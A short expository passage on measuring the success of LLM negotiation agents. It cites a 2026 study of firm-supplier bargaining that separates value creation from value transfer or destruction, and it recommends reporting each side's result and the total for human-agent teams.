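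A bargaining team's own share doesn't fully measure its success. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms and their suppliers, distinguishes agents that create value from those that transfer it to the other side or destroy it through delay or bad deals. Experimenters can make the same distinction for human–agent teams by reporting each side's result as well as the total.
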